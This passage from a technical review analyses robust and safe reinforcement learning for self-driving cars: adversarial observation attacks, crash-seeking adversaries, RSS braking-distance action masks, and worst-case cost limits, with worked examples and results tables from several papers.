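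The large constant comes mostly from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 times 100. Roughly 100 steps matter, and at any of them one wrong action might cost the entire remaining return. A more careful count avoids charging for the same loss twice. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that at each step the attacked car acts differently with probability at most $\tau$. The two drives coincide until the first difference, after which the loss is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up over the possible times of the first difference gives

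$$\text{loss}\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma(1-\tau)},$$

which is 76 $R_{\max}$ for $\tau=0.031$. That is at least possible, but it still allows the car to lose three quarters of the largest return there could be. A 3% chance of a different action per step means a 96% chance of at least one in 100 steps, and nothing in the divergence rules out that the first one causes a crash.

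Much smaller divergences give useful bounds. The bound of Zhang and colleagues falls below 100 $R_{\max}$ when the divergence is below about $1.8\times10^{-5}$. At $4\times10^{-12}$, close to what He and colleagues report for their own policy, it is 0.05 $R_{\max}$. The bound is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so a divergence 100 times smaller makes it only 10 times smaller. The SR-MDP penalises the divergence itself, so its penalty shrinks faster than the possible loss.

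The bound strictly requires the largest policy change in any state, but the measured figures are averages over test drives. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) call such worst-case bounds overly pessimistic and prove a version that averages over the states the policy visits. The constant is the same, and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so a mean divergence of $7\times10^{-4}$ again gives a bound of about 620 $R_{\max}$. The averaged version justifies the calculation if the test attack was the worst one in each state, but it doesn't make the result more useful.

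Experiments give a better idea of how well policy change tracks lost return. Zhang and colleagues attacked simulated walking robots in two ways, with the same limit on the false readings. In one attack, they searched for the readings that changed the policy most. In the other, they used separately learned action values to search for the readings that led to the most harmful action. They tested robots with ordinary training and robots whose training included a penalty on policy change, much like $J_o$.

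| Robot and training | Return without attack | Under the policy-change attack | Under the value-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Hopper, with penalty | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,236 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d, with penalty | 4,487 | 4,343 | 2,168 |

The policy-change attack reduced the ordinary Walker2d robot's return by 3%, and the value-based attack reduced it by 80%. A designer who tested only with the first attack would have thought this robot safe. Still, the penalty raised the return under the value-based attack in both tasks, and more than doubled it for Walker2d. Policy change seems more useful as something to reduce in training than as a measure of the damage an attack can do.

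The same experiments support training on true states with a penalty, as He and colleagues do. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the Hopper's observations in half of its training steps, the trained agent earned only 174 even without an attack. In the video game Pong, where actions are discrete as in the driving task, agents with ordinary training scored a perfect 21 without an attack but −21 under attack. Agents trained with a penalty still scored 21 under attack.

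### No policy may be best everywhere

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no such policy when an adversary perturbs observations, at least among stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step and look only at the current observation. Their example has three states in a ring. At each step the agent either stays or moves to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of the first state or staying in the second or third, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can make any state look like any other, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$.

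| Policy | From the first state | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the first, stay in the others, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always make it choose the wrong action by changing the state it sees. The last three policies ignore the observation, so the adversary can't affect them. To earn 100 from the second state, the agent has to stay there whatever it sees. But then it also stays in the first state, where staying earns nothing and the coin flip earns 50, so no policy does best from all three states.

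The SR-MDP has the same problem, even though its perturbations never reach the road during training. On the same ring, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha$ so close to 0 that only $J_o$ counts, the first policy in the table has a policy shift of 1 in every state. This subtracts 0.1 per step, so the policy gets 90 from each state. Always staying has no policy shift and still gets 100 from the second and third states, but it gets 0 from the first. Only a policy that stays in every state can get 100 from the second state, so again no policy is best from all three.

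This happens because $J_o$ in one state depends on what the policy does in similar states, so changing an action in one state alters the penalty in others. A designer can still maximise the average over a chosen distribution of starting states. That distribution becomes part of the problem, and the best policy may change with it, but the seven-part definition of the SR-MDP doesn't include one.

### Adversaries that aim for a crash

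He and colleagues describe the contest between the policy and the adversary as zero-sum. Two later papers on driving argue against zero-sum adversaries. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driving reward mixes safety with speed and comfort. An adversary that opposes the whole reward may slow the car down or make the ride rough instead of causing crashes, which are the failures that matter. They also criticise adversaries that choose each perturbation for its immediate effect, because small errors over several steps can add up to a crash that none of them would cause alone.

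The reward used by He and colleagues shows when the first argument applies. Driving at 25 m/s instead of 35 lowers the reward by 0.25 per step, so four slow steps lower it by more than the 0.85 penalty for a crash at 35 m/s. If a crash reduced the return only through this penalty, an adversary trying to lower the return would do better to slow the car down. But a crash that ends the drive also forfeits all later rewards, worth up to 99 at $\gamma=0.99$, which makes it by far the most damaging outcome. He and colleagues record crashes as the end of a drive, but their printed training target for the action values doesn't use this record. Whether their adversary had much to gain from a crash therefore depends on details of the code.

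The argument also applies to only half of the SR-MDP's adversary, $J_d$, which includes speed and comfort because action values do. $J_o$ contains no reward, so its adversary can instead waste effort on harmless changes of behaviour. The criticism of one-step attacks applies well to $J_o$. $J_d$ does account for later rewards, through the action values, but only for one bad action at a time and not for a planned series.

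Fan and colleagues' alternative, IGCARL, is a general-sum game in which the adversary earns 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, while the car earns its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for a crash. At each step, the adversary picks a target acceleration for the car. A gradient search then finds a false observation, with no component off by more than $\epsilon$, that brings the car's choice as close as possible to that target. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary over whole drives, so early perturbations get credit for a later crash. Unlike the car in an SR-MDP, this car acts on the false observations during training. Two constraints keep it stable: its actions on true observations must carry a low crash risk, as estimated by the adversary's action values, and false observations may change its actions only slightly.

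Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, keep the crash-seeking adversary in their method, CARRL, but let it attack at most 5 of the 30 steps in a drive, so it has to learn when to attack as well as how. Because attacked steps are rare, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each of the car's training batches from them.

Both groups of tests used an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic in the SUMO simulator. The baselines were three ordinary methods (PPO, SAC and TD3), two safety-oriented ones (SAC-Lag and FNI), and DARRL, the defence-aware method that He, Huang and Lv published in 2024. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the target lane without a crash.

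| Largest shift $\epsilon$ | IGCARL | Best baseline against it | CARRL | Best baseline against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 (several) | 100 | 100 (PPO, FNI) |
| 0.01 | 96.0 | 99.2 (SAC) | not tested | not tested |
| 0.03 | 74.5 | 57.3 (DARRL) | 96.3 | 68.0 (SAC-Lag) |
| 0.05 | 87.2 | 68.2 (DARRL) | 95.6 | 48.2 (SAC-Lag) |
| 0.07 | not tested | not tested | 61.3 | 38.7 (SAC-Lag) |

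The two methods were tested against different attackers and neither paper compares them, so the table can't be used to rank them. Fan and colleagues report a gain of at least 27.9% for IGCARL, measured relative to DARRL's success rate at $\epsilon=0.05$. That is 19 percentage points, and at $\epsilon=0.01$ IGCARL was slightly behind several baselines. CARRL's headline 22.66% reduction in collisions is in percentage points.

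IGCARL and DARRL both had higher success rates with shifts of up to 0.05 than with shifts of up to 0.03. This is odd because an attacker allowed the larger shifts could always use smaller ones. Either the search missed stronger attacks, or agents trained for the larger shifts were simply better. Either way, these success rates can't be treated as worst-case results.

Without an attack, CARRL was slower than PPO, averaging 11.0 m/s to PPO's 13.0. Wei and colleagues also trained a variant whose adversary could attack at every step. In tests with attacks at every step, CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions than this variant, but it also completed fewer turns (its success rate was 6.5% lower), so more of its drives ran out of time. Part of CARRL's robustness probably comes from waiting.

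None of these comparisons tests the zero-sum assumption. DARRL's adversary already seeks collisions, and the variant of CARRL differs only in how often the adversary may attack. The papers don't report an experiment that trains the same car against the same kind of planning adversary and changes only the adversary's goal, from causing crashes to reducing return. The trained cars were also tested against the kind of attacker they had trained against, which gave them an advantage.

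The evidence for planning and timing is stronger. PPO completed every turn without an attack, but only 12.7% when the attacker could perturb five steps by up to 0.05. In Fan and colleagues' tests, TD3's actions changed least among the baselines under small one-step perturbations, yet it completed only 5.3% of turns against the planning adversary at $\epsilon=0.05$. Even without attacks, TD3 completed only 74.4% of turns, but the size of the drop suggests that keeping one-step policy changes small, which is what $J_o$ rewards, is not enough protection.

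### The case for zero-sum

Training against the strongest adversary that attacks the return gives a lower bound on the return, as in a robust MDP. Training against the strongest crash-seeking adversary gives an upper bound on the crash rate but doesn't limit how much return is lost. For example, the toy car that mistakes every truck for a clear road loses its entire return without crashing. A crash-seeking adversary gets no reward for causing this failure, so a car trained against that adversary might never learn to avoid it.

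The theory is also simpler when the game is zero-sum. Against a fixed policy, either kind of adversary faces an ordinary MDP and so doesn't need to randomise, as Zhang and colleagues show for attacks on the return. The two kinds differ when both sides learn. In a finite zero-sum game with randomised strategies, every equilibrium gives the same payoff, which is 0.5 in the lane-blocking game from the background section. A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so two training runs can both reach an equilibrium and still produce cars of different quality.

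A general-sum game lets the designer change the adversary's goal without changing the car's reward. In a zero-sum game, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty until crashes dominate, and that penalty is also part of the car's reward. With the reward of He and colleagues, standing still for ever instead of driving at 35 m/s lowers the discounted return by about 63 at $\gamma=0.99$, so a penalty above that makes an immediate, certain crash the adversary's best target. If an attack causes a crash only one time in ten, the penalty has to be about 630, which could easily teach the car not to drive at all.

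An adversary that tries to lower the return is the better choice when the designer wants a guarantee about the return, while one that tries to cause crashes is better for finding them. Testing a policy against a crash-seeking adversary takes little extra work, even if the policy was trained against the return-lowering one.

### Making the four choices

Schott and colleagues classify attacks partly by what is perturbed, whether the goal is an immediate change or a long-term reward, and whether there is a specific target. They warn that if the set of allowed perturbations is extremely large, training produces a policy that gives every action the same probability. These distinctions and the results above suggest a rough guide.

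| Choice | How to make it | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| What to perturb | Match the expected fault: observations for sensor errors, actions for faulty controls, transitions for road conditions and other drivers | The policy withstands its training adversary but fails when the tests change something else, such as how hard other vehicles brake |
| How much | Take the limit for each quantity from measured errors, in its own units | Too large: the policy does nearly the same thing in every state, and nominal return falls sharply. Too small: ordinary sensor noise exceeds it |
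| The adversary's goal | Use lost return for a guarantee about return, and crashes for finding crashes. Use policy change mainly as a training penalty | The attack changes the policy a great deal but the return hardly at all, or it slows the car when the concern was crashes |
| Planning horizon | Use one-step attacks if errors are brief and unrelated, and planned ones if they can persist or build up | A planned attack within the same limits does far more damage than the one-step attack used in training |

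## Encoding safety: a mask on actions or a limit on costs

An adversary that tries to change the policy or lower the return may never try to cause a crash, so the SR-MDP needs a separate safeguard. He and colleagues use a mask, which removes actions that would bring the car too close to another vehicle. The main alternative is to limit the expected cost of unsafe behaviour, even under the worst attack. The mask checks every decision but depends on correct rules and accurate sensor readings. Because the cost limit applies to an average over whole drives, it covers the later consequences of each action, but individual drives can exceed it.

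### How the mask removes an action

If $z_a$ is the policy network's score for action $a$, and $m_a$ is the mask's entry for it (0 if allowed, $-\infty$ if forbidden), the masked policy is

$$\pi_s(a|s)=\frac{e^{z_a+m_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b+m_b}}.$$

Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, a forbidden action has probability zero, however high its score. The allowed actions keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the scores are 2 for accelerating, 1 for keeping speed, and 0 for braking and for each lane change. Without a mask, the car accelerates with probability 0.56 and keeps its speed with probability 0.21, and the other three actions have probability 0.08 each. If the mask forbids accelerating, keeping speed rises to probability 0.48 and each of the other three actions to 0.17.

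He et al. write this step as $\text{softmax}(\pi+M_s)$, where $\pi$ must be the scores. If $\pi$ were probabilities, the softmax would flatten them, and a car whose policy gave probability 1 to keeping its speed would keep it only 40% of the time, even with no actions masked.

The mask needs no training, so it works from the first step, when the policy is still close to random. A crash penalty in the reward has no effect until the car has crashed a few times.

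### A minimum distance based on braking

The mask's rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua based it on the legal duty of care in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under that duty, a driver should allow for other people's reasonable mistakes, but not for everything they could do. One RSS rule is to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop in time if it brakes hard.

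Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019), in *Vision Zero*, adapted this rule to gentler braking, and He and colleagues use the adapted version. The rear car increases its braking at a steady rate $j_{\max}$ (the jerk) until its deceleration reaches $a_{\min,r}$, and then holds it until the car stops. The minimum distance is

$$D_{\min}=\left[v_rT+\tfrac12a_rT^2-\tfrac16j_{\max}T^3+\frac{\big(v_r+a_rT-\tfrac12j_{\max}T^2\big)^2}{2a_{\min,r}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,f}}\right]_+.$$

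Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $a_r$ is the rear vehicle's initial acceleration, and $a_{\max,f}$ is the hardest braking expected from the front vehicle. $T$ is the time until the rear vehicle reaches its full braking or stops, whichever comes first. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

For example, a car travels at 30 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s. The car's initial acceleration is 0, its jerk is 4 m/s³ and its full braking is 4 m/s², while the front vehicle may brake at 8 m/s². The car therefore takes $T=1$ second to reach full braking.

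- During that second the car covers $30-\frac46=29.3$ m and slows to 28 m/s.
- It needs another $28^2/(2\times4)=98$ m to stop.
- The front vehicle stops in $25^2/(2\times8)=39.1$ m.

The car travels about 88 m further than the front vehicle before both have stopped, so the minimum distance is about 88 m.

For lane changes, He and colleagues multiply this distance by a factor $n$ greater than 1. The formula alone assumes that the car changes lanes instantly, and they point out that the gap may shrink during a real lane change. With $n=1.2$, the 88 m becomes 106 m. A multiplier adds no margin when the minimum distance is zero, as when a car at 15 m/s moves in behind one at 30 m/s.

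| Gap at or below its minimum | Action the mask forbids |
|---|---|
| To the vehicle ahead in the same lane | Accelerate |
| To the vehicle behind in the same lane | Brake |
| To the vehicle ahead or behind in the left lane | Change left |
| To the vehicle ahead or behind in the right lane | Change right |

The mask never forbids keeping speed, however short the gap. This may be a practical choice, because the softmax is undefined if every action is forbidden. The printed rule for the right lane uses the distance to the front-left vehicle and the minimum for the rear-left one. These must be misprints, since the paper's illustration uses the front-right vehicle.

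### What the guarantee depends on

He and colleagues present the mask as a guarantee of collision safety. A theorem does support RSS, which Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes as rules that guarantee collision avoidance if drivers comply with them. For the rule about the car ahead, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state three conditions: the rear car starts at a safe distance, the front car never brakes harder than $a_{\max,f}$, and the rear car makes the "proper response" whenever the distance becomes unsafe, braking at least as hard as the formula assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, also requires this response whenever the distance is unsafe.

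The mask doesn't enforce safety. When the gap ahead is too short, the mask stops the car from accelerating but doesn't make it brake, so the car can keep its speed until it hits the vehicle in front. The learned policy has to prevent that collision, and the theorem doesn't cover learned policies.

If the gap behind is also too short, the mask can cause the collision. Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, and another vehicle follows 60 m behind it at 30 m/s. With the same braking values as before, the minimum distances are 88 m ahead and 71 m behind, so the mask forbids both accelerating and braking. If nearby traffic also rules out changing lanes, the car can only keep its speed. Unless another driver reacts, it hits the vehicle ahead after 8 seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² would have matched the speed of the vehicle ahead in 2.5 seconds and used only 6 m of the gap.

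RSS would allow the car to brake here. Under RSS, the following driver is responsible for the gap behind the car, and the driver in front must only avoid braking harder than $a_{\max,f}$, which is 8 m/s² in the example. He and colleagues added the rule against braking, which conflicts with the proper response. A better mask would prioritize the gap ahead. When that gap is too short, it would forbid keeping speed and always allow braking.

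The SR-MDP car brakes at a fixed 2 m/s², so the formula should also assume no more than that. With $a_{\min,r}=2$, the minimum distance in the first example rises from 88 m to 193 m. If the mask instead assumes 4 m/s² and the front vehicle brakes to a stop when the car is 88 m behind it, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 20 m/s, even if it immediately applies its full 2 m/s².

The mask also checks the gap only before the action. At a gap of 89 m, the car from the first example may accelerate. If each decision lasts one second, the gap then shrinks to 83 m, but the higher speed requires 100 m. The original RSS distance allows for this because it is calculated with the rear car accelerating throughout its response time before it starts to brake. The gentler version leaves out the response time, so it has no such allowance.

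Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, but even a car that follows RSS perfectly can be in a collision. In their example, a car with traffic on all sides can't stop the others from driving into it. The car that He and colleagues tested had no collisions in its test drives, which suggests that the mask and the policy work well together in that traffic but doesn't prove that the mask prevents collisions. They leave theoretical guarantees to future research.

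### True or false distances

He and colleagues don't make clear whether the mask uses true or perturbed distances when an adversary attacks the observations. It may well use perturbed distances, because it takes the car's state as input and the car receives perturbed states in the attacked tests.

If the mask uses true distances, it can stop a dangerous action that the policy chose because of a false reading, but this requires a second set of sensors that the attack doesn't affect. If the mask uses the perturbed distances, an error can make it allow a dangerous action. For example, if a true gap of 80 m appears as 90 m, the mask allows the car to accelerate even though the gap is below the 88 m minimum.

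A designer can allow for such errors by calculating the minimum distance for the worst values consistent with the readings. Suppose each speed may be off by 1 m/s and the distance by 10 m. The car may be going 31 m/s behind a vehicle going 24 m/s, which needs 99 m, and the true gap may be 10 m shorter than measured. The mask should then allow acceleration only if the measured gap is above 109 m. The car has to keep a longer gap, but this protects against any error within those limits, whether from an attacker or a dirty sensor.

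The attacks that He and colleagues use don't test this weakness directly, because their adversary tries to change the unmasked policy $\pi$ and the observation term $J_o$ doesn't include the mask. But a small error near the threshold can change the masked policy greatly. Suppose $\pi$ accelerates with probability 0.9 and takes each other action with probability 0.025, at both the true and the perturbed state, so $J_o$ is zero. If the true gap is just below the minimum and the perturbed gap is just above it, the mask forbids accelerating at the true state and allows it at the perturbed one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two masked policies is then 0.76 out of a possible 1. An adversary that measured the change in $\pi_s$ would look for such errors.

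### A limit on costs in the worst case

A robust constrained MDP puts the safety requirement into the optimisation problem:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\Delta}\ R(\pi,\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\Delta}\ C(\pi,\Delta)\le d.$$

$R(\pi,\Delta)$ is the expected discounted return and $C(\pi,\Delta)$ is the expected discounted cost when the perturbation $\Delta$ affects the drive, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. The perturbation may be a false observation, a disturbance or a change in the transition probabilities.

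The toy car from the background section shows what is lost with the combination. The limit on its expected discounted cost is again 3, and left changes may again succeed as rarely as one time in five. The table shows the worst case for the best policy under each requirement.

| Requirement | What the car does when blocked | Worst-case return | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit for the estimated model | Changes left with probability 0.58 | 2.71 | 4.22 |
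| Robust return, no cost limit | Always changes right | 5.63 | 4.38 |
| Robust return and robust cost limit | Changes right with probability 0.49 | 3.86 | 3.00 |

Only the last policy keeps its cost within the limit in the worst case. Its return is about a third lower than that of the robust policy without a limit.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda$ times the excess cost from the return:

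$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big\{\min_\Delta R(\pi,\Delta)-\lambda\big(\max_\Delta C(\pi,\Delta)-d\big)\Big\}.$$

As in the group's earlier lane-change method, training raises $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The SR-MDP's trade-off coefficient $\beta$, by contrast, is fixed.

Unlike with the mask, the car can learn to brake under a cost limit. Crashes caused by keeping speed add to the cost, whether or not the designer foresaw the danger. But if a crash costs 1 and the limit on the undiscounted cost is 0.01, a policy that crashes once in a hundred drives still meets the limit. The car may also exceed the limit many times while it is learning.

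### Attacks that raise the reward

An ordinary cost limit gives little protection against false observations. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) fed false observations to simulated robots that had learned to stay within a cost limit (*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*). In the run tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs costs when it exceeds a speed limit or crosses a boundary. In the circle tasks, it earns reward for circling but must stay inside a region smaller than the circle.

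One of their attacks looks for the false observation that leads to the highest reward. This can make a policy unsafe because the best safe policy has the highest return of all policies within the cost limit, so any behaviour with a higher return must break the limit. The toy car's best policy under the ordinary cost limit has a return of 4.82 and a cost of exactly 3. An attack that made the car change left at every opportunity would raise its return to 6.16 and its cost to 3.84, so a designer who monitored only the return would think the car had improved.

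In Car-Run, with readings altered by at most 0.05, this attack raised the reward from 561 to 625 and the cost from 0.16 to 184. In Car-Circle, it raised the cost from 1 to 89 but lowered the reward from 447 to 296, which made it easier to notice.

Liu and colleagues compared two defences. One penalised policy change, the same idea as $J_o$, and the other trained the robot during the reward-raising attack.

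| Task | Cost under attack, no defence | Cost under attack, penalty on policy change | Cost under attack, trained under attack | Reward without attack, no defence | Reward without attack, trained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184 | 12 | 0.04 | 561 | 498 |
| Ant-Run | 121 | 123 | 1.6 | 703 | 596 |
| Car-Circle | 89 | 94 | 1.7 | 447 | 275 |

The penalty helped in Car-Run but not in the other two tasks. Training under attack worked in all three, but it lowered the reward earned when there was no attack, by 39% in Car-Circle.

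These results are a reason for caution about relying on $J_o$ for safety. The SR-MDP's adversary also never tries to raise the reward, because the dynamics term $J_d$ makes it look for low-value actions. In driving, unsafe actions can similarly raise the reward, since following too closely and squeezing into small gaps both save time. The mask may block some of these actions, but an attack that also deceives the mask could still succeed.

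A learned limit may also fail against a kind of attack it was not trained on. The defence-aware method of He, Huang and Lv (2024) has a cost limit, but it completed only 57% to 68% of its left turns under the larger crash-seeking attacks described in the previous section.

### Errors that build up over time

Real sensor errors often persist. A badly aligned radar may drift a little further off at each step instead of jumping around at random. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study attacks with this property. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the attack has to satisfy

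$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad\bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\alpha$ here is a growth factor and has nothing to do with the SR-MDP's mixing weight. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a first step of 0.01, the perturbation can grow to 0.021 and then to 0.034. It also has to stay within an overall limit $\epsilon$.

Their method, TCRL, trains a network to estimate the highest cost that false observations could cause:

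$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

The set $\Omega(s')$ contains every action that the policy might take at $s'$ if its observation were off by up to $\epsilon$. TCRL keeps this worst-case cost below the limit without training an attacker. The printed training target has a minimum in place of the maximum, presumably by mistake, since a minimum would give the best case. Two further constraints limit how strongly rewards at different times correlate and how quickly the spread of rewards changes, to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

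Xu and colleagues tested TCRL on four simulated robot tasks, against a time-linked attack and Liu and colleagues' max-cost attack, which searches for the observation that leads to the highest cost. The table gives the average costs.

| Task | Time-linked attack: no robust training | Time-linked attack: max-cost training | Time-linked attack: TCRL | Max-cost attack: max-cost training | Max-cost attack: TCRL |
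|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the time-linked attack in every task, but by a large margin only for the ball. The headline result, a cost up to 190.77 times lower, comes from Car-Run and compares TCRL with training on random noise. Max-cost training had already cut the cost there to 0.4. Under the max-cost attack, max-cost training did better than TCRL in all four tasks.

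Most of the protection comes from the worst-case cost estimate. When Xu and colleagues removed it, the cost under the time-linked attack rose from 1.6 to 27.6 in Ball-Run and from 0.2 to 20.5 in Car-Run. When they removed only the reward constraints, the reward fell in all four tasks, but the cost stayed below 3 in each. The cost estimate allows any error up to $\epsilon$ at every step, so it covers slow drifts even though it does not link errors over time.

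The time-linked attacker tries to lower the reward and raise the cost at once by choosing actions with a low value of $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, where $Q_r$ is the ordinary action value. Against TCRL, it caused a lower cost than the max-cost attack in every task, although it is supposed to be the worst case. It also failed to lower the reward, which rose from 760 to 900 in Car-Run.

### One adversary or two

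Combining the two aims can fail for a general reason. The adversary that most harms the reward need not be the one that most harms safety, as Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) point out in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*. The following example compares two possible attacks on one driving policy, using invented numbers and a cost limit of 3.

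| Attack | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Other drivers slow down | 2 | 1 |
| Another driver cuts in | 8 | 5 |

The worst return is 2 and the worst cost is 5, so the policy is unsafe. A single adversary that minimises the return minus $\lambda$ times the cost cannot find both worst cases at once, whatever the value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, the totals are 1 for the slow traffic and 3 for the cut-in, so the adversary chooses the slow traffic. Training then measures a cost of only 1, well below the limit, and lowers $\lambda$ further, so the violation goes undetected. At $\lambda=2$, the totals are 0 and −2, so the adversary chooses the cut-in. This reveals the violation but gives a return of 8, when the return could fall to 2.

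For an ordinary constrained MDP, a suitable price $\lambda$ turns the limit into part of the reward without changing the best achievable value, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limit. Ganguly and colleagues explain that this generally fails in the robust version, because the return and the cost each need their own worst case. They replace the ordinary price with a penalty that applies only above the limit. In terms of costs, their problem is

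$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\Delta}\ \Big[R(\pi,\Delta)-\lambda\max\big(C(\pi,\Delta)-d,\,0\big)\Big],$$

with a fixed, high $\lambda$. There is still only one adversary, but its target depends on the policy. With $\lambda=10$, the totals in the example are 2 and −12, so it chooses the cut-in and exposes the violation. Once the policy has improved so that a cut-in costs only 2.5, the penalty disappears and the adversary goes back to reducing the return. In this example $\lambda$ has to be above 3, and in general the designer doesn't know the threshold in advance.

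Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns a model of the environment and tracks the model's uncertainty. They prove that the average shortfall in return and the average violation per episode both tend to zero as training continues, if the model's error estimates are reliable, the environment is smooth and learning it is not too hard. The bounds grow exponentially with episode length, so they guarantee little for a drive of 200 steps.

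RHC-UCRL was tested on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright, while an adversary disturbed the motion. On the cart, it reached a reward close to the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit of 30. The same method without a constraint earned slightly less reward, and its cost stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000. On the pendulum, the unconstrained method earned more reward but was never safe. These tests show that the penalty works, but not that it works better than an ordinary Lagrangian, because the only comparison was with a method that ignored safety.

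*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses two adversaries, one that attacks safety and one that attacks the return. It also shows how to build a mask with a proof of safety. The central idea is the robust invariant set, which contains the states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever, whatever the adversary does. A state can be safe now and still lie outside this set. For example, a car 5 m behind a much slower truck hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash.

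To find the set, Li and colleagues define a function $h(x)$ that is at least 0 when state $x$ is safe, and a safety value $Q_h$ that records the lowest $h$ the system will ever reach under the best policy and the worst disturbances. It satisfies

$$Q_h(x,u,a)=\min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_{u'}\min_{a'}Q_h(x',u',a')\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the agent's action, $a$ is the adversary's and $x'$ is the next state. Inside the set, the policy gives zero probability to every action for which some disturbance makes $Q_h$ negative. Li and colleagues prove that a policy with this property never leaves the set. Outside it, the policy ignores the reward and takes the safest action available.

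This is also a mask, but it tests where each action can lead instead of whether the present gap is long enough. In the earlier example, the car travels at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s. If the car makes a decision every second and can brake at up to 4 m/s², and the front vehicle may start braking at 8 m/s² at any moment, the car can safely accelerate only at gaps of at least 131 m and keep its speed only at gaps of at least 118 m. At shorter gaps it has to brake. The SR-MDP's mask allows the car to accelerate at gaps above 88 m and keep its speed at any gap.

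The proof applies to systems with finitely many states and actions, where the current state and both sides' actions fully determine the next state. For larger problems, Li and colleagues train neural networks and replace the exact mask with a learned penalty in each state. They tested this algorithm, DRAC, on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a walking robot. Only DRAC and a version without the second adversary stayed safe in all conditions, and DRAC earned considerably more reward. Two standard safe-learning methods were safe without disturbances but not under attack. The attacks came from DRAC's own training, which probably gave it an advantage. The attacks were physical forces, and the agent always observed the true state, so the results don't apply to false sensor readings.

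### When to use a mask, a limit or both

A mask is the better choice when the agent has few actions, a designer can calculate the danger from current measurements, and some safe action is always available. Following another vehicle on a highway fits these conditions well if the mask can force the car to brake and allows for sensor errors. A mask is also better when even one accident during training is unacceptable, since a learned limit offers little protection early in training.

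A cost limit suits harm that builds up over a drive, such as near-misses or hard braking. It also suits danger that no simple rule can capture, such as a busy junction where safety depends on how other drivers respond. The limit should apply to a separate worst-case estimate of the cost, because an adversary that lowers the return may never cause the violations.

For a self-driving car, it makes sense to use both a mask and a cost limit. The mask would enforce braking distances, and the limit would cover situations that the mask's rules leave out. The designer could also assign a cost to every step at which the mask removes the policy's preferred action. The car would then learn to drive so that it seldom needs the mask, and would be less likely to crash if a false reading switched the mask off.

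## What the trade-off coefficient does

The trade-off coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the adversarial objective $J_\Delta$, which adds a change in behaviour to an action value. A designer therefore can't state $\beta$ in a single unit, as they could a braking distance in metres or a cost limit in near-misses. Working out the adversary's best reply shows that $\beta$ both penalizes policies that react to a shifted observation and gives extra weight to the value of the worst action in each state.

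### The adversary's best reply

For a single state, He and colleagues write the objective $J(\pi,\Delta)$ as the policy's average action value plus $\beta J_\Delta$. The adversary's best reply puts all the weight of $\Delta_d$ on the worst action and uses the shift that changes the policy most, which gives

$$\min_\Delta J(\pi,\Delta)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\beta\,\min_a Q(s,a)-\beta(1-\alpha)\max_{|\Delta_o|\le\eta_1}J_o.$$

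A trained adversary only comes close to this minimum.

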